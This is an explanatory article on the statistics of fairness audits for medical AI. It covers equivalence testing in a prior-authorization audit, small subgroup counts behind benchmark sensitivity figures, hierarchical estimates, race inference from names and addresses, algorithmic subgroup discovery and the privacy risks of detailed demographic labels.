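Anterior makes software for prior authorization, in which a US health insurer decides whether to cover a treatment before the patient receives it. The software reads the patient's documents, applies the insurer's rules, and either recommends approval or passes the case to a human reviewer. In *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System*, Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane (2026) checked their company's software against nurses' decisions on 7,166 cases. They counted any disagreement with the nurse as an error and decided in advance that a difference of less than 5 points between groups would not matter in practice.

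An ordinary significance test checks whether two groups' results differ by more than chance would explain. In a small group, chance can produce large differences, so a system can pass the test because the auditor had too little data. An equivalence test instead requires evidence that the groups are alike. The auditor sets the largest acceptable difference, calculates a 95% interval for the real one, and claims that the groups are alike only if the whole interval is within the limit. If the interval crosses the limit, the result is inconclusive.

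| Comparison | Cases | Error rates | 95% interval for the difference, in points | Chance of detecting a 5-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, men | 6,505 | 5.8%, 6.3% | −1.7 to +0.7 | 100% |
| Aged 22–50, aged 51 and over | 6,786 | 5.8%, 6.3% | −1.7 to +0.7 | 100% |
| Low, high socio-economic status | 1,929 | 5.9%, 5.7% | −2.6 to +2.8 | 88% |
| Non-White, White | 920 | 6.7%, 7.3% | −4.8 to +3.7 | 51% |

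No row shows a statistically significant difference. For sex, age and socio-economic status, the data also rule out a gap of 5 points, or even 3. The interval for race only just fits within 5 points, and the test would have missed a real 5-point gap about half the time. When the team adjusted for the insurer's rules and one other characteristic, the interval for race crossed the 5-point limit in all three versions. The team correctly calls the result on race inconclusive.

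The race comparison rests on 164 non-White patients' cases, with about 11 errors. Anterior took race from the documents, which didn't record it for 87% of cases. Among the cases with a label, 18% were non-White. If the same share applies to the rest, the full set contains about 1,300 non-White patients' cases. About 430 such cases would have given an 80% chance of ruling out a 5-point gap in error rates, if the true rates are equal. Anterior therefore probably had enough non-White patients, but the documents recorded race for too few of them.

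A five-point limit is also generous when the usual error rate is about 6%, because a group with an 11% error rate would have nearly twice the usual rate and still be within the limit. The error rate also combines two mistakes with opposite effects, 230 wrong approvals and 203 needless referrals to a reviewer. If one group had 4% needless referrals and 2% wrong approvals, and another had the reverse, both would have a 6% error rate, but the first group would face needless delays twice as often. Because "non-White" merges everyone else into one group, even a conclusive result would not have supported separate claims about Black or Asian patients.

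*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends that auditors label a group "unresolved" when it is too small for a firm result. In its simulations, a test detected a planted 15-point gap in about 9% of runs when the group had 5 members and in about 95% when it had 120. If auditors suspect harm in a group too small to test, the paper advises them to examine how the system makes its decisions, including the information it uses and the organisation's documented practice. At Anterior, that could mean checking whether the insurers' rules require records that some patients are less likely to have.

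### Two tumours behind a score of 0%

In *BenchX*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 12 AI models that look for pancreatic tumours on CT scans. Their benchmark contains 85,355 scans from six collections. They call the racial disparities "severe and systemic" and report near-zero sensitivity for Black and Pacific Islander patients in most of the top models. In the Merlin collection, from Stanford, 8 of the 12 models had 0% sensitivity for Black patients.

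The other four models all scored exactly 50%, which suggests that only two of the scans from Black patients showed a tumour. The F1 score, which combines missed tumours and false alarms, makes it possible to check:

F1 = 2 × found / (2 × found + false alarms + missed)

One model, Swin UNETR-T, had a sensitivity of 50%, correctly cleared 52.2% of the healthy scans and had an F1 of 5.6%. These results are consistent with a group of two tumours and 69 healthy scans, in which the model would have found one tumour, missed the other and raised 33 false alarms, for an F1 of 2/36, or 5.6%. With four tumours and the same sensitivity and false alarm rate, the F1 would have been about 10%.

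Black patients had only two tumours, so a score of 0% means that a model missed both. MedNeXt, the best model overall, found 40% of the tumours in White patients in the same collection. A model with the same sensitivity for Black patients would miss both tumours 36% of the time. The true sensitivity could be anywhere from 0% to 84%. The agreement of eight models adds little evidence, because they were trained on the same data and tested on the same two tumours. Pacific Islander patients had a single tumour, so every model scored either 0% or 100%.

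*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates how lopsided a small group's results must be before they can count as evidence of bias. By the same reasoning, if a model usually finds 40% of tumours, the smallest group that could provide that evidence has six tumours, all of them missed. The model would miss all six by chance 4.7% of the time, just under the usual 5% threshold.

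Two other collections in the benchmark also have results for Black patients. The tumour counts in the table follow from the published percentages.

| Collection | Tumours in Black patients | MedNeXt's sensitivity, Black patients | MedNeXt's sensitivity, White patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merlin | 2 | 0% | 40% |
| N-California | 6 | 0% | 44% |
| E-Coast | 20 | 55% | 43% |

Across all three collections, MedNeXt found 11 of about 28 tumours in Black patients (39%) and about 43% of those in White patients. The N-California result deserves a follow-up, because a model with 44% sensitivity would miss all six tumours only about 3% of the time. But in the collection with the most cases, the model did better for Black patients. The evidence is too thin to support either the description "severe and systemic" or a claim that the models are fair.

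The conclusion that top models fail completely on patients under 20 has the same problem. In E-Coast, that age group also seems to have had two tumours, and 8 of the 12 models found both. The benchmark's size makes it easy to miss how little data supports these figures. About 65% of its scans have no recorded race, 3% are from Black patients, and the results tables give percentages without the number of tumours.

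Chen and colleagues also trained MedNeXt on extra, artificially generated tumours. Its sensitivity in E-Coast rose from 55% to 95% for Black patients and from 43% to 95% for White patients. By the same calculation as before, false alarms for Black patients rose from 0 to 18 in 184 healthy scans. Training on artificial tumours may well improve a model, but the number of patients in the test stays the same.

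### Borrowing strength from similar groups

Adding data from more years or hospitals can make the groups larger, but combining hospitals carries risks because they differ. Pooling two hospitals' chest X-rays, for example, created racial gaps that neither hospital had on its own.

A statistical model can also combine a small group's own result with that of its broad category. The group's figure is imprecise, while the category's figure is precise but mostly describes other people. A hierarchical model averages the two, with this weight on the group's own figure:

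w = τ² / (τ² + p(1 − p)/n)

Here τ (tau) is the standard deviation of the differences between detailed groups in the same category. Suppose the category's sensitivity is 85%, τ is 5 points, and the system detected 70% of the 47 Cuban cases. The Cuban figure then gets a weight of 0.48, and the combined estimate is 0.48 × 70% + 0.52 × 85%, or about 78%. Its margin of error is about 7 points, compared with 10 for the Cuban figure alone.

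The formula can also be used to find the sample size at which the objection to finer categories fails. If τ is 5 points, the weight reaches one half at about 51 sick patients. Above that number, a group's own data describe it better than the category's figure does, even though the margin of error is nearly 10 points. If the detailed groups differ less, with a τ of 2 points, the number rises to about 320. A small sample is therefore a good reason to distrust a detailed figure, but the broad figure is a safe substitute only if the groups within it are similar.

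Borrowing strength from similar groups can hide a group that the system serves badly. If the true sensitivity for Cuban patients is 70%, the method will still report about 78% on average. If a group has five sick patients and the system detects two of them, the combined estimate is 81%, which looks almost normal. Auditors should publish the raw counts next to the combined figure. They also have to decide which groups count as similar, which brings back the old disputes about categories. The estimate for Brazilian patients would draw on data from White patients under one scheme and from Hispanic patients under another.

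*A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* recommends this kind of averaging or a correction for small samples, because its error formulas were unreliable for groups smaller than about 200.

### Inferring race from names and addresses

When records lack race, auditors often estimate it with Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding (BIFSG), which combines data on names and neighbourhoods. Suppose equal numbers of Black and White Americans have a patient's surname, so the odds that the patient is Black rather than White are 1 to 1. If Black Americans are four times as likely as White Americans to live in the patient's neighbourhood, the odds become 4 to 1. If the patient's first name is also twice as common among Black Americans as among White Americans, the odds become 8 to 1, an 89% probability that the patient is Black.

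In *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied*, Gosciak, Koenecke and colleagues (2025) tested how delays in recording race affect measurements of disparities. They had the records of more than 5 million patients at over 1,000 primary care practices in all 50 states, with the date of every update. For many patients, race was recorded only after several visits, so they could compare an audit based on the labels available at the time with one that included the later labels. At individual practices, errors of 10 points or more in the estimated rate of a condition were not uncommon. Inferring the missing labels was fairly accurate for individual patients but did not significantly reduce the errors in measured disparities across the health outcomes studied.

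One likely reason is that the method's mistakes aren't random. Suppose a system detects illness in 90% of sick White patients and 73% of sick Black patients. Of 1,000 sick Black patients, 800 live in mostly Black areas, where the system detects illness in 70% of them. The other 200 live in mixed areas, where it detects illness in 85%. The method labels the first group Black and the second White, so the auditor measures a sensitivity of 70% for Black patients, and the 17-point gap appears to be about 20 points. Random labelling errors, like those in the software that estimates skin tone, would have made the gap look smaller. An auditor needs some true labels to tell which kind of error dominates.

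The method also returns only broad categories, so it cannot identify detailed groups. Cuban and Dominican patients share many surnames, and a patient named Lee might be Chinese, Korean, Black or White. The method can add patients to an audit by broad category, but the audit would still count Cuban patients only as Hispanic.

### Letting an algorithm choose the groups

In subgroup discovery, an algorithm groups patients with similar data, without using labels, and the auditor measures the system's performance in each group. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, trained a model to detect an enlarged heart on chest X-rays and tested it on 22,281 images. The records had unusually detailed labels, and the team compared 17 recorded groups, such as women, Black patients and people with fluid in the lungs, with 15 groups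 that the algorithm found.

Sensitivity ranged from 0.39 to 0.60 across the recorded groups and from 0.10 to 0.98 across the discovered ones. Bissoto and colleagues conclude that the discovered groups reveal gaps that audits by recorded categories miss. But the algorithm formed those groups using a general description of each image from a separate AI model and the tested model's own prediction.

An algorithm that uses a model's predictions to sort patients into groups can create a large spread in sensitivity even when no group of patients is worse off. Suppose a model flags 100 of 200 sick patients and misses the other 100 at random. The algorithm puts 90 of the flagged patients and 10 of the missed ones in group X, and the rest in group Y. Sensitivity is then 90% in group X and 10% in group Y. The difference comes from sorting patients by the model's predictions, and nothing about the patients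 explains it.

The group with the highest sensitivity, 0.98, fits this explanation. The team describes it only as "positive preds", meaning that the model gave its members high scores. Its specificity, the share of healthy people whom the model correctly clears, was 0.02, so the model called almost everyone in the group ill. The team also lists high or low predictions among the defining features of three other groups. Without these four groups, sensitivity ranges from 0.10 to 0.50. That range is still about twice as wide as the one for the recorded groups, but the predictions may have influenced the remaining groups too. Of the 15 groups, only "positive preds" had an AUROC significantly different from the rest, and selecting patients with similar scores would itself lower AUROC. A fairer test would form the groups from the images alone and measure how much of the spread remained.

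The group with the lowest sensitivity, 0.10, contains many men with a high body mass index (BMI). Its margin of error implies that it had only about 40 sick patients, of whom the model found about four. Bissoto and colleagues suggest sending patients with these characteristics to a specialist instead of relying on the model. But sensitivity was 0.48 for all men and 0.47 for all patients with a BMI over 40, about the same as for the whole dataset. A hospital that followed this advice would refer many men for whom the model may work as well as it does for other patients.

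Algorithms that discover patient groups are more useful for suggesting what to test next. When the team added artificial marks to some X-rays, the algorithm separated all four combinations of marks without any information about them. On the unaltered images, one of the groups on which the model performed worst included many patients with pacemakers, which the main labels did not cover. Retraining the model with attention to that group raised its balanced accuracy on images with pacemakers from 70.0% to 73.2%. That result comes from 200 images, so a handful could account for the gain.

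The discovered groups mostly reflected how staff had taken the X-ray, such as from the front or the side, and had little to do with race. But when patients were grouped by recorded race, sensitivity was 13 points higher for Black patients than for the whole dataset, and specificity was 5 points lower. An algorithm's clusters also can't replace named groups in a fairness claim, because a patient or regulator can't check a promise about "group A6".

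### Privacy and the misuse of labels

Recording more characteristics would solve some of these problems, as it would have for Anterior, but patients may have good reasons to refuse to share them. *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021) reports anecdotal evidence that some people object to race in risk scores because they fear others will misuse the data. Gosciak and colleagues cite a lack of trust among patients and health workers as an obstacle to collecting data on race. The danger may be greater for other labels, including sexual orientation. A record of nationality could help the authorities find someone without legal status.

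Detailed labels also make it easier to identify people, even in data without names. Suppose a hospital has 600 Korean patients, of whom 20 identify as gay or bisexual. Splitting those 20 by sex and ten-year age band would leave one or two people in many groups. An audit that reported "0 of 1 detected" for one of these groups could reveal a patient's diagnosis and orientation to anyone who knew them.

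The privacy risk is highest in the smallest groups, where an audit by one hospital is also least informative. A hospital can leave out a sensitivity based on one patient, since publishing it would add little. Hospitals that pool their results get larger groups, and they can keep individual records on site by sharing only counts. Pooling works only if they all record the same detailed groups, which is a good argument for a common standard such as OMB's.

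Refusing to collect demographic labels does not prevent discrimination. The 2019 audit found bias in software that did not use race, and it could do so only because the hospital had recorded race. A hospital can limit misuse by letting patients decline to answer, keeping the labels out of the system being tested and letting only the auditors see them. Developers could also publish more of the information they already have. According to a review that Bissoto and colleagues cite, fewer than 4% of FDA-approved AI devices include information on race or ethnicity, and fewer than 1% include information on socio-economic factors. Some of those developers may lack the data, but fewer than 19% report results by age, which almost every medical record contains.
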